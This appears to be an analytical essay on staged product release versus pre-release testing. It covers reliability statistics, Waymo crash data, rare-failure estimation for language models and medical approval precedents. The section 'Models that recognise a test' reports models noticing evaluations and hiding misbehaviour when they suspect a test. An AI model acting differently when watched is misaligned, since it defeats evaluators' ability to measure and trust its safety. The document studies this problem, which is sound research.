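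If every failure is reported, the rule stops nearly all products that fail once in 10,000 uses and very few that fail once in 100,000. If only a tenth of failures are reported, it misses nearly all products that fail once in 10,000 uses. A developer who knows what share of failures is reported could restore the 97% chance by making the stage ten times as large, but this would also make the possible loss ten times as large.

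Suppose a tenth of users get the product first. They reach 100,000 uses in about five weeks, and the developer then releases it to everyone for the rest of the year unless there have been five failures. The expected gain is about $6.8 million, compared with $5.9 million for releasing to everyone at once and leaving the product on sale all year. The expected gain with a month of extra testing was $6.2 million before subtracting the cost of the tests.

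Staging helps far more if the tests may have missed something. With a 5% chance that a condition of real use raises the failure rate to 1 in 1,000, releasing to everyone for the year has an expected loss of $3.9 million. The staged plan has an expected gain of $6.4 million, because a product that bad would reach its fifth failure after about 5,000 uses. But this assumes the early users encounter the condition. If they never do, and nobody checks for failures after the wider release, the staged plan has an expected loss of about $0.8 million.

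A more cautious developer could start smaller and use each result to size the next stage. With $50,000 at risk per stage, the first stage would be 10,000 uses. If none failed, the upper bound would fall to 1.5 in 10,000, and the same $50,000 would allow 25,000 more uses. If none of those failed, the third stage could be 150,000 uses, and completing it without a failure would bring the bound below break-even. *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2024) finds a similar pattern in an economic model where society learns about a technology's risks over time. The best pace of adoption in the model is gradual and typically speeds up.

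### Conservative Bayesian inference

The four-rate posterior depends on a full prior, which may be hard to defend. Bishop and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires much less. In its simplest form, the assessor supplies only the probability P that the product has no dangerous design fault and so will never fail in the specified way. The method makes the worst possible assumption about everything else.

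Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, proved what that assumption is. The worst prior puts all the remaining probability, 1 − P, on a single failure rate q. After n uses without failure, the probability that the next m uses also bring none is then

[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ⁺ᵐ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ⁿ]

and the assessor chooses the q that makes this smallest. A q near 1 is not the worst, because a few clean uses would rule it out. A q near 0 isn't either, because the product would almost never fail. The worst value lies in between. With P at 90%, 10,000 clean uses behind it and 30,000 ahead, it is about 1 in 21,000, and the probability of no failure is 95%.

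The result depends only on the prior probability P and the ratio of future to past use, so a P of 90% always supports 95% confidence over three times the use so far. Figures from Bishop and colleagues show that other ratios require different priors.

| Future use as a multiple of past use | Prior probability needed for 95% confidence | Time covered after one year, constant fleet | Time covered after one year, steadily growing fleet |
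|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50% | 2.4 months | 1.1 months |
| 1 | 82% | 1 year | 5 months |
| 3 | 90% | 3 years | 1 year |
| 10 | 93% | 10 years | 2.3 years |
| 100 | 95% | 100 years | 9 years |

Someone who thinks a fault is as likely as not can still be 95% confident about a short extension, but their confidence about a very long one comes almost entirely from the prior.

The last column is shorter because a growing fleet uses up its allowance faster. If a factory adds vehicles at a constant rate, total use grows with the square of time. Suppose the allowance is k times past use, t is the time since production began and h is the further time covered. Then (t + h)² = (k + 1)t², which gives

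h = (√(k + 1) − 1) × t

For k = 3, h equals t. A jump in production shortens the period again. In one example with k = 5, doubling production after five years cuts the period from 7.2 years to 5.8.

Bishop and colleagues use this to pace the growth of a fleet. In one example, five specialised vehicles run for two years before the factory starts adding ten a month. At that point the period covered drops to 10 months. If the factory adds only three a month for the first year, the period never drops below 15.4 months.

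In the running example, a developer with a 90% prior could follow 10,000 clean tests with 30,000 uses, which is about one day's use by everyone. Each clean stage would quadruple the total number of tests and uses, so five stages would take the total past 10 million. Each stage could have up to a 5% chance of a failure, but the chance of any failure across all five would be at most 10%, because the product has a 90% chance of never failing.

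A prior that looks pessimistic can give much more confidence than this worst case. Suppose the assessor keeps the 90% probability that the product has no faults, but treats every failure rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely if it does have faults. A faulty product would then fail in half its uses on average. But 10,000 clean uses rule out nearly all of those rates, and the chance of a failure in the next 30,000 uses falls to about 1 in 120,000, compared with nearly 1 in 20 under the worst-case method. Strigini and Povyakalo call the uniform prior's apparent caution deceptive for this reason.

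### Failures, updates and unusual early users

A single failure destroys the confidence this method provides, because it proves that the product has a fault. The assessor has said nothing about how often a faulty product fails, so in the worst case it fails almost every time. Strigini and Povyakalo count this as a strength, because when a product that people believed free of faults fails, its owner normally withdraws and repairs it, which creates a new product that needs its own evidence.

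That defence is reasonable for a simple safety system, but not for a product whose benefits justify occasional failures. In the running example, a product that fails once in 100,000 uses would bring a net gain of $8 million a year, yet it has a 26% chance of failing during the first 30,000 uses. Bishop and colleagues accept that their method becomes inadequate once a fleet has driven so far that it would have accidents even if it were acceptably safe.

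Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extend the approach to products that have failed. The assessor must give probabilities for at least three ranges of failure rate, because with only two, confidence stays at zero however many successes follow the failure. In one comparison, the assessor wants about 99% confidence in 46 further uses without failure. With a uniform prior, this requires 4,602 uses if none fails and 9,229 if one does. If the assessor keeps only the probabilities that this prior gives to three ranges, divided at 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, it requires 46,861 uses with no failure and 52,320 with one, or roughly five to ten times as many.

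Developers of complex products also struggle to claim a substantial chance of no faults. Bishop and colleagues suggest claiming that the failure rate is probably below some very low figure, which gives almost the same results over short periods. In their example, an assessor is 80% confident that a driverless car has no more than one accident in 100 million kilometres. This supports 90% confidence over three times past use, so a developer can run one car for a month, then three, then nine. The approximation holds for about the first 100 vehicle-months. After that, the assessor needs further evidence, such as more simulated driving, to support a lower figure.

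The method assumes that neither the product nor its use changes. After an update, a developer can still count the earlier record if it can show that the new version is at least as safe. Bishop and colleagues warn that showing this can be difficult with machine learning, where repeated attempted fixes may make the failure rate fluctuate without lowering it. Early use can also differ from later use. For example, one test car can't sample all the regions where a later fleet will drive.

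### Setting stage sizes automatically

Companies that update websites and apps often choose the size of each stage by rule of thumb. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023), in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, describe an algorithm that calculates it from a risk budget:

1. The company sets the total harm it will accept and a small probability, such as 5%, of exceeding it.
2. It divides that probability among the stages. With ten equal stages, each gets about 0.5%.
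3. In each stage, a random group of users receives the new version and the others keep the old one. The difference between the groups gives an estimate of the harm or benefit.
4. The algorithm updates its estimates of the effect and of the remaining budget. It then finds the largest group for the next stage that keeps the chance of overspending within that stage's share.
5. The group can grow to half of all users, which makes the comparison most precise. If even the smallest group would be too risky, nobody gets the new version in that stage.

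The algorithm assumes that one user's result doesn't affect another's and that past stages predict the next. The researchers tested it on five patterns of results, simulating 5,000 releases for each pattern. Each release had ten stages of 500 users. In four patterns, the release exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, well within the 5% allowed. In the fifth, the new version became worse at every stage, and the algorithm failed to control the risk because it based its estimate for the next stage on earlier ones.

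They also compared the algorithm with a real six-stage release at LinkedIn, using simulated users because individual data were private. When the algorithm held back part of its budget for later stages, it produced roughly the same schedule that LinkedIn's staff had chosen without an explicit budget.

These tests involved effects that appear across many users, not rare disasters. At a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, a stage of 500 uses has only a 5% chance of producing any failure. If the developer in the running example estimated the variation in results from a few stages without failures, it would find almost none, and the algorithm would expand the release quickly. To avoid that, the developer would have to include the possibility of rare, severe failures in the prior.

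### Detection, withdrawal and the harm one stage can do

Releasing in stages is useful because detecting failures and withdrawing the product take time. Without those delays, the developer could release to everyone, stop at the fifth failure and lose no more than $100,000. At a failure rate of 3 in 10,000, each month of delay costs about $4.2 million if everyone has the product and $42,000 if 1% of users do. But 1% of users would take a year to reach 100,000 uses. *Automating Staged Rollout with Reinforcement Learning* (Pritchard, Nagaraju and Fiondella, 2022) describes the same tradeoff for software, where a smaller stage limits the disruption from a defect but takes longer to reveal it.

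Meta has automated much of this process for its own software. *Making Deployments Safe at Meta* (KL, Korenkov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that compares updated machines with unchanged ones and usually restores the old version if the updated ones do worse. Crashes show up quickly, but some faults emerge only after hours of use. Engineers can switch off some checks in the smallest stages, where there is too little data to draw a conclusion. Teams start to ignore a check that often raises false alarms. Over a year, Meta reduced its false-alarm rate from 12.1% to 2.7%.

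Some failures take time to appear however many people use the product. A program with a memory leak, for instance, runs normally until the device has no memory left. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) presents a statistical method for such cases and applies it to a real software release, in which half the devices received the new version. With it, engineers can check the results continuously and stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough. No statistical method can detect a drug's ten-year side effects in the first year, though, so a stage also has to last long enough for slow failures to appear.

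The developer or regulator must also be able and willing to stop the release. Viscusi and Zeckhauser note that the FDA, like any agency, hesitates to admit past errors, and that patients already taking a drug may want to keep it. The diabetes drug Avandia stayed on sale in the United States despite considerable evidence linking it to heart attacks, while Europe withdrew it. In medicine, the follow-up studies that would justify a withdrawal may arrive late or not at all. An AI developer can't recall a model that people have already downloaded.

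When a company can't reverse an expansion, the speed of expansion matters more. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026), in *Technology Speed Limits*, model a company that may know more than its regulator but may also care less about harm to others. The regulator limits the company to the speed it would choose if it ran the expansion itself, and adjusts that limit as evidence arrives. In the model, no other policy gives society a better worst-case guarantee, whatever the company privately knows. A company that goes slower than the limit doesn't weaken the guarantee, because it does so to keep the option of stopping if bad news arrives. The regulator still needs a prior to calculate the limit.

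Finally, releasing in stages works only if a small stage limits the harm. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. A release to 1% of those machines would have crashed at most 85,000. But if one failure could release a dangerous pathogen, restricting the product to 1% of users would make the first failure less likely but no less harmful, and the developer would learn of the danger only after the disaster.

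## Can testing before release narrow the estimate?

People who would test first and people who would release in stages disagree about how much a developer can learn before release. Two papers from 1993 argue that developers of the safest systems can learn very little by then. Civil aviation commonly allows its most critical systems one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Ricky Butler and George Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that no practical amount of testing could show that software meets this limit. By the rule of three, the test would have to run for 3 billion hours without a failure, which would take one machine about 340,000 years and 1,000 machines running together about 340 years.

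Engineers often try to avoid testing a system directly for a very low failure rate by building it from less reliable parts. If two separately written programs each failed once in 100,000 hours and their failures were unrelated, both would fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. Butler and Finelli objected that programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs, so the programs may fail together far more often. Measuring how often they do takes about as much testing as measuring the combined system directly.

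Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If someone starts with no knowledge of the failure rate and the system runs for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours without failing is about t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, there is an even chance of another 1,000 but only about a one in a million chance of another billion. To be 95% confident that the system will get through a given period without failing, the developer must first test it for 19 times as long without a failure. The alternative is strong evidence from another source, such as a mathematical proof or the record of similar systems, but Littlewood and Strigini doubted that any such evidence was strong enough.

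How much this matters depends on the failure rate the developer has to show. In the running example, 60,000 tests without a failure would be enough, and many developers could afford to run that many.

### Miles without a death

Driverless cars are a harder case. American drivers had about 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles in 2013. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2020) cites a RAND Corporation study which calculated that a fleet must drive 275 million miles without a fatality to show with 95% confidence that it matches that rate. This distance is again three divided by the rate. A single fatality would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles.

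Zhao and colleagues then used conservative Bayesian inference to account for what the assessor believed before the road tests. If the assessor is 90% sure that the car is at least 100 times as safe as a human driver, the requirement falls to 69 million miles. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs odds of 19 to 1 (95% confidence), so the clean record has to be only 2.1 times as likely for the very safe car as for one slightly worse than a human driver. An assessor who starts at 10% needs a record 171 times as likely, which takes 476 million miles. An assessor who starts at 95% needs no test miles.

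The reduction in testing therefore comes from the prior, which the developer has to justify with other evidence. Zhao and colleagues suggest getting that evidence from a simple back-up system that brings the car to a safe stop, because engineers can check it by conventional methods.

### Waymo's record by severity of crash

By June 2026, Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver. It compares its crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, adjusted for the areas where its cars drive most. The crash counts in the table are calculated from Waymo's published percentages, and the intervals use the same exact Poisson method as the company.

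| Type of crash | Human rate per million miles | Waymo's crashes | Waymo's rate per million miles | 95% interval for Waymo's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 3.77 | about 183 | 0.67 | 0.58 to 0.78 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 1.61 | about 80 | 0.29 | 0.23 to 0.37 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.21 | about 3 | 0.01 | 0.002 to 0.03 |

The record is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer serious crashes than human drivers on these streets, since even the top of the interval is less than a sixth of the human rate. But with only three such crashes, the top of that interval is 14 times the bottom, compared with 1.3 times for injuries of any kind. Results for single cities are much weaker evidence. Waymo reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes in Atlanta, but human drivers would have had only about two over the same 8.6 million miles, and a fleet only as safe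 as human drivers would have a 15% chance of having none.

Waymo's record is weak evidence about deaths alone, which the company groups with serious injuries. Even if none of the three crashes was fatal, the upper bound from 271.3 million miles would be 1.10 fatalities per 100 million miles, just above the human rate of 1.09. One fatality would raise the bound to 1.75. The human rate is also an imperfect comparison because it covers the whole country and all types of road.

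Deaths may not have fallen by the same percentage as injuries, because driverless cars don't crash in the same ways as human drivers. Injury crashes between vehicles at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%.

An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety also found an overall rate of 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo, against 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). The study covered about 50 million of Waymo's miles from 2021 to 2024. Benzinga's *Waymo Robotaxis Crashed 68% Less Than Human Drivers in Three Major Cities* (2026) reports that Austin was the only city where Waymo had the higher rate. Analysts caution that the cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026).

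Waymo built this record largely by running a taxi service, so the evidence comes from use and supports releasing in stages. Road tests alone would have taken far longer to cover the same distance.

### Risk scores for each prompt

AI developers can run tests much faster than car companies can drive, and they can learn more from each test than whether the product passed. A language model usually chooses each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so it may refuse a harmful request thousands of times and then comply. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 313 harmful requests to Meta's Llama-3.1-8B. When the model gave one reply to each, always choosing the most likely next piece of text, 1.6% of the requests produced a harmful answer, but 74% did so at least once in 10,000 sampled replies.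 *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (Broadwater, 2026) similarly found that models with comparable scores on a few replies per prompt could have very different failure rates under repeated sampling.

The probability that a given prompt produces a harmful output can therefore serve as a measure of how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use it to forecast failures that no test has produced:

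1. Measure the probability p of a harmful output for each prompt in a test set of, say, 1,000.
2. Convert each p into a risk score, −ln(−ln p).
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line relating each score to the logarithm of the share of prompts that score at least as high.
4. Extend the line to estimate the highest score among, say, 100,000 prompts.

For example, suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a 1 in 9 million chance of producing a harmful output, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 3,000 chance. The line predicts a 1.8% chance for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 14% for the worst in 100,000. The developer would have a warning even though 1,000 tests would probably show no failure.

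Jones and colleagues tried this on two of Anthropic's Claude models and their base versions, using prompts that asked how to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. From sets of 100 to 1,000 prompts, they forecast how likely the worst prompt among 10,000 to 90,000 was to get a harmful answer. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or about fiftyfold, so some forecasts must have missed by far more than a factor of ten. In most experiments they measured the probability of one fixed harmful text, which takes little computation but may differ from the probability of a useful answer.

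The failure rate is an average over all uses, so it differs from the worst prompt's probability of a harmful output. That probability matters most when an attacker can reuse a prompt that works, or when one failure would be a catastrophe. Jones and colleagues also combine the probabilities across prompts to estimate the chance of at least one harmful output.

The forecast did worse on real users' prompts. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) applied it to prompts marked as toxic and measured the probability that a model's reply began with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models. Sampling noise tends to make the forecast too high, so the likely causes are scores that rise faster than the line or kinds of prompt missing from the test set.

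Their remedy is to train the model so that its failures are easier to forecast. They repeatedly split a large set of prompts at random into a small test set and a large set that stands in for deployment, then adjust the model to reduce the error in forecasting the large set's highest scores from the small set's scores. In a game where a small language model had to keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60, or the typical error by a factor of about eight. Ordinary safety training cut the squared error by less than a factor of six. For an agent that had to avoid traps in a simple grid, the factors were 14 for their method and 15 for ordinary training, so their method had no advantage there until they also corrected the forecasts afterwards.

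A forecast can also become more accurate because the model becomes more dangerous. When Schwarzer and Niekum trained without a safeguard, the forecast improved, but the highest chance of leaking the password rose from about 11% to over 50%. Their main method therefore ignores any adjustment that would improve the forecast by raising a risk score. Training might still shift failures to where the score misses them, for instance by making the model leak the password later in its reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from each of their larger models and found 388 leaks before training and none after.

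### Making failures common on purpose

Measuring a very small probability for a single prompt by counting is itself expensive. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, a standard method for rare events. They add a direction to the model's internal activity that makes it more willing to give harmful answers, sample from this altered model, and correct for the change:

estimated probability = average of [harmful (1) or not (0) × probability under the real model ÷ probability under the altered model]

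If the altered model is 5,000 times as likely as the real one to write a certain harmful answer, each such answer counts as 1/5,000 of a failure. If half of 500 samples were such answers, the estimated failure rate would be 1 in 10,000. Drawing 500 samples from the real model and finding no failures would only put the upper bound at 6 in 1,000.

These estimates matched ordinary counts while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, both on five models given harmful requests and on two given questions that invite flattery or invented facts. A saving that large would settle the running example, where the developer has 10,000 clean tests and needs 60,000. But Angell and colleagues measured it for single prompts, and a product's failure rate also depends on which prompts people use. They tested fairly small models on single exchanges and used another model to judge which outputs were harmful.

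Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start from two versions of a model, one before and one after training that made a failure rarer. The method has three steps:

- **Amplify:** reverse the change that the training made to the model's output probabilities, and keep going in that direction until failures are common.
- **Locate:** scan outputs at different strengths, without judging them, to find one where failures are common but the failure rate hasn't begun to level off.
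- **Estimate:** judge about 1,000 outputs at that strength, then extrapolate back to the real model along a straight line for the logarithm of the failure rate.

The slope of the line comes from the failing outputs. Comparing each one's probability under the two versions shows how quickly it becomes more likely as the strength increases. In one case, 124 of 1,024 outputs failed at a strength 5.5 steps away from the trained model. If each step back cut the failure rate by a factor of five, the trained model would fail about once in 58,000 attempts.

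The failures were security mistakes in short pieces of code written by the model Qwen3-8B, such as comparing secret codes in a way that leaks information through timing. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct counts, at rates down to a few in 100,000. Direct counting can take hundreds of thousands of outputs at such rates. Importance sampling was more accurate on the shortest pieces of code, with a typical error of 19% instead of 36%, but it needed about four times as many judged outputs.

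On longer code, both approaches were sometimes far off. One extrapolated estimate was eight times too low and another was five times too high. In one task, importance sampling gave estimates more than 60 times too low because the altered model never produced the failures that the real one did. The developer can't detect this problem from the samples alone. Reichherzer and colleagues found it only by comparing the samples with failures found by direct counting, which importance sampling is meant to make unnecessary.

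### The cost of guessing too low

Which method is best depends partly on whether an estimate that is too low is worse than one that is too high. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, propose a scoring rule that makes this choice explicit. If the true probability is q and the estimate is p, the penalty before weighting is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from t = q to t = p

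The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when a method returns an estimate of zero. The exponent α sets the penalty for underestimates relative to overestimates. With ε close to zero and α at 1.5, a tenfold underestimate receives the same penalty as a tenfold overestimate. At α = 2, the underestimate's penalty is 4.8 times the overestimate's.

Parulekar and Liu compared four methods for estimating how often a small model makes a particular token (a word or part of a word) its top choice. The true probabilities, which researchers had measured with about 4 billion samples for each type of input, ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. At α = 1.5, Parulekar and Liu's own method won or tied. At α = 2, a rival method won because it tends to overestimate. Two methods that search for inputs triggering the output often found none and returned zero. The models had only one to four layers,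 so the ranking may not hold for large ones.

Someone who averages over possible failure rates should avoid a method that overestimates, because it would add a hidden safety margin to the decision.

### Missing inputs and rewordings

All of these methods can get more information from a given set of prompts, but none can measure the risk from a kind of prompt that the set leaves out. Schwarzer and Niekum give the example of a model that is likely to fail on one prompt in 100 million. A test set of a million prompts would probably include no such prompt, while a deployment of ten billion would include about 100. If the model's scores on common prompts are unrelated to its scores on rare ones, no forecast from the common ones can succeed. Schwarzer and Niekum can train a model to make the two more alike, but that requires examples of the rare kind during training.

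Even a very precise estimate of the failure rate for one wording of a request is a poor guide to the failure rate in use, because rewording the request can change the rate greatly. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the target model. For one request, Microsoft's Phi-4 had an estimated probability of giving a harmful answer of 5 in a trillion with the original wording and 1.5 in 1,000 with the worst rewording. If users chose among the 26 wordings equally often, the average would be at least about 6 in 100,000, more than ten million times the estimate for the original.

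They did use 30% of the reworded requests to predict the worst risk in the other 70%. But they split the rewordings at random, so nearly every original request had versions in both groups. The result shows that a sample of wordings can predict the risk from other wordings of the same requests, which is much easier than predicting it for new kinds of request.

### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave better because it recognises that it is in a test. In *Stress testing deliberative alignment for anti-scheming training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models often mentioned in their written reasoning that they might be in a test, and that this awareness made covert misbehaviour less frequent. In one evaluation, a specially trained version of OpenAI's o4-mini showed no case of one kind of misbehaviour in 2,800 runs. The rule of three would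 put the upper bound on the rate of that misbehaviour at about 1 in 900, but only for conditions in which the model is equally likely to suspect a test.

Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and it recognises a share r of them. Then n tests without a failure give only as much evidence about normal use as (1 − r)n unrecognised tests. If the product in the running example recognised 90% of its 10,000 tests, its clean record would be equivalent to 1,000 unrecognised tests, and the upper bound on its failure rate in normal use would rise from 3 in 10,000 to 3 in 1,000, which is 60 times the break-even rate. If it recognised every test, the record would set no bound. The developer usually doesn't know r, since a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

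Better sampling doesn't correct this. Importance sampling estimates how the model responds to the prompt as written, so if the prompt looks like a test, the estimate may be accurate for testing but not for deployment. Forecasts from the highest risk scores have the same problem. More realistic tests help, but one forecast from Williams and colleagues' simulation of deployment was still about 20 times too low.

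### Checking forecasts against real use

Most experiments on AI models compare a forecast with further samples from the same collection of prompts. Developers could check forecasts better by publishing them with intervals before each release, then counting the failures among real users. Suppose the intervals spanned a factor of ten and contained the later rate about 95% of the time, including for models that can recognise tests. Developers could then rely on tests for many release decisions, and early use would add much less information about the failure rate. If the later rates were often above the intervals, more testing of the same kind would be a poor substitute for releasing in stages.

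Such a check would take at least 59 independent forecasts without a miss to show, with 95% confidence, that the intervals miss less than 5% of the time. Forecasts for several behaviours of one model count as fewer than the same number of independent forecasts because they may share the same mistake. Developers would also have to detect nearly all the failures. For the rarest failures, the check is as impractical as the tests that Butler and Finelli rejected, because a product that failed once in a billion uses, with 10 million uses a year, would fail about once a century.

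## What upper-bound requirements achieved in drug and device approval

Regulators have required upper confidence bounds for some medical products since the 1990s, even though a drug company has to find patients and wait for data. This experience offers some evidence on whether such requirements prevent enough harm to justify the burden. An AI developer can collect data faster, by sampling a model thousands of times in a day.

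### What ordinary approval can detect

Most drugs reach the market without such a requirement. ICH's *Population Exposure* (1995), a guideline shared by regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States, covers drugs for long-term treatment of conditions that aren't life-threatening. Under the guideline, a company should have treated about 1,500 people, including 300 to 600 for six months and 100 for a year. The table applies the rule of three to a side effect that no one in the group has had.

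| Patients treated | Highest rate the clean record leaves open |
|---|---|
| 1,500, for any length of time | 1 in 500 |
| 600 for six months | 1 in 200 |
| 300 for six months | 1 in 100 |
| 100 for a year | 1 in 33 |

ICH itself gives the last figure as 3%. It doesn't expect trials before approval to characterise side effects that occur in fewer than 1 in 1,000 patients. A side effect that occurs in 1 in 1,000 patients has a 22% chance of not appearing among 1,500 people. If the problem also occurs without the drug, as heart attacks do, a few extra cases would be hard to notice.

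The number of patients studied before approval is often close to the guideline. For new medicines approved in Europe between 2000 and 2010, the median was about 1,700 patients, or about 440 for drugs for rare diseases.

The guideline asks for more patients in some cases, including when a similar drug has caused a specific serious harm, when healthy people take a preventive treatment that will help only a few of them, and when a drug might increase deaths from an already common cause. The first two cases apply to rotavirus vaccines and the third to diabetes drugs.

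### Rotavirus vaccines

Rotavirus causes severe diarrhoea in infants. Wyeth began selling RotaShield, the first rotavirus vaccine in the United States, in 1998. Surveillance then linked the vaccine to intussusception, in which one part of the bowel slides into the next and can block the bowel. The vaccine caused about one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants, and Wyeth withdrew it in October 1999.

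The trials before RotaShield's approval recorded five cases among about 10,000 vaccinated infants and one among about 4,600 who received a placebo. The rate was 2.3 times as high in the vaccinated group, but the exact 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 0.3 to more than 100. The difference was not statistically significant, and the vaccine was approved although the trials could not rule out a large increase in risk.

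Merck was developing a rival vaccine, RotaTeq, and decided to test it for this one side effect on a much larger scale. Heyse, Kuter and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine*, describe the design from the company's side. The vaccine had to meet two conditions, which an FDA advisory committee approved unanimously in 2000:

- An independent board learned of each confirmed case and whether the infant had received the vaccine. It could recommend stopping the trial as soon as vaccinated infants had significantly more cases.
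- At the end, the upper limit of the 95% interval for the risk ratio, vaccine against placebo, had to be 10 or less. This covered the 42 days after each dose.

A limit of 10 was stricter than it sounds because Merck expected only about eight cases among 60,000 infants. With eight cases, the trial would pass if they were split evenly between the vaccine and placebo groups, but fail if five were in the vaccine group. Merck planned to add infants in groups of 10,000 if the results from the first 60,000 were inconclusive, and it needed one such group. Heyse and colleagues estimate that a trial of fixed size would have needed about 85,000 infants.

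*Safety and efficacy of a pentavalent human-bovine (WC3) reassortant rotavirus vaccine* reports six cases of intussusception among 34,035 vaccinated infants and five among 34,003 on placebo. The estimated risk ratio was 1.6, with an interval from 0.4 to 6.4, and the upper bound was low enough to meet the trial's safety requirement. The vaccine also cut hospital admissions and emergency visits for the main types of rotavirus by 94.5%.

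The upper bound alone gave limited protection. At the placebo group's rate, a ratio of 6.4 would mean about eight extra cases per 10,000 infants, several times RotaShield's estimated excess. The rule for stopping early was stricter, partly because it applied separately to the week after each dose, when most RotaShield cases had occurred. In simulations, a vaccine with RotaShield's pattern of risk had an 85% to 91% chance of triggering that rule, compared with 6% for a harmless vaccine.

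Later surveillance found a risk that the trial was too small to detect. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* examined more than 500,000 first doses of RotaTeq and estimated 1.1 extra cases per 100,000, with an interval from 0.3 to 2.7. This is about a tenth of RotaShield's excess, and at that rate about 0.4 extra cases would be expected among the 34,000 infants vaccinated in the trial. Relias Media's *Rotavirus Vaccine and Intussusception* gives one to six extra cases per 100,000 for the newer vaccines in high- and middle-income countries, and reports that a large study in Africa found no excess.

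RotaShield might have stayed in use under the expected-value rule, at least in poor countries. Around 2000, rotavirus killed roughly 1 child in 300 worldwide. A vaccine that prevented half of those deaths would have saved about 17 lives per 10,000 children and caused one extra case of intussusception, so the benefit would have been larger even if every extra case was fatal. In the United States, few children died of rotavirus, but about 150 in every 10,000 were hospitalized with it. One extra case of intussusception would have to be as bad as roughly 100 admissions to cancel the benefit. This comparison leaves out the damage a harmful vaccine can do to parents' trust in other vaccines, which withdrawing it may not repair.

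After the RotaTeq trial, even a developer using maximin would have chosen the vaccine in places with the average death rate, because eight extra cases of intussusception per 10,000 infants, even if all were fatal, would be fewer than the 17 deaths prevented. Before the trial, a developer weighing the value of information would probably have wanted to run it for the United States, where about 4 million infants a year might receive the vaccine. The trial also resembled a first stage of release, since it limited exposure to about 35,000 infants and had a stopping rule.

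The United States had no rotavirus vaccine from October 1999 until RotaTeq's approval in February 2006, and the disease caused roughly 55,000 to 70,000 hospital admissions there each year. Most new vaccines were tested on only 5,000 to 10,000 people before approval. If a trial of that size had brought RotaTeq to market two years sooner and most infants had received it, the country might have avoided around 100,000 admissions. Those admissions have to be weighed against the protection that the larger trial provided, though earlier approval might have prevented fewer of them if parents who remembered RotaShield had refused a vaccine with less testing.

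### The limits of 1.8 and 1.3 for diabetes drugs

Regulators approve drugs for type 2 diabetes for lowering blood sugar, but heart disease is the leading cause of death among the people who take them. In 2007 a pooled analysis of 42 trials linked rosiglitazone, sold as Avandia, to 43% more heart attacks and 64% more cardiovascular deaths. FDA (2018) also lists earlier warnings. In trials of muraglitazar, which its developers abandoned, 35 of 2,374 patients on the drug died or had a heart attack or stroke, as did 9 of 1,351 in the comparison groups, a ratio of 2.23.

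The FDA restricted sales of rosiglitazone (Avandia), but its review eventually found neither a cardiovascular benefit nor a risk, according to AJMC's *Cardiovascular outcomes trials now a mainstay of ADA sessions*. By then, the dispute had led to a requirement for every new diabetes drug. The finding weakens Viscusi and Zeckhauser's use of Avandia as an example of a dangerous drug that stayed on sale too long.

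The FDA's *Diabetes Mellitus* (2008) guidance set limits on the risk ratio, which is the rate of events such as heart attack, stroke and cardiovascular death among patients taking the new drug divided by the rate in the comparison group.

| Upper end of the 95% interval for the risk ratio | What the company had to do |
|---|---|
| 1.8 or higher | Run a larger safety trial before applying for approval |
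| Between 1.3 and 1.8 | Run a trial after approval to bring the upper end below 1.3 |
| Below 1.3 | Usually no further cardiovascular trial |

In the second and third cases, the drug's benefits also had to outweigh its risks. The guidance warned that an estimated ratio of 1.5 would not be reassuring even if the upper bound was below 1.8.

The number of events determines how hard these limits are to meet. If the two groups are the same size and have D events between them, the upper end of the interval is approximately

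estimated ratio × exp(3.92/√D)

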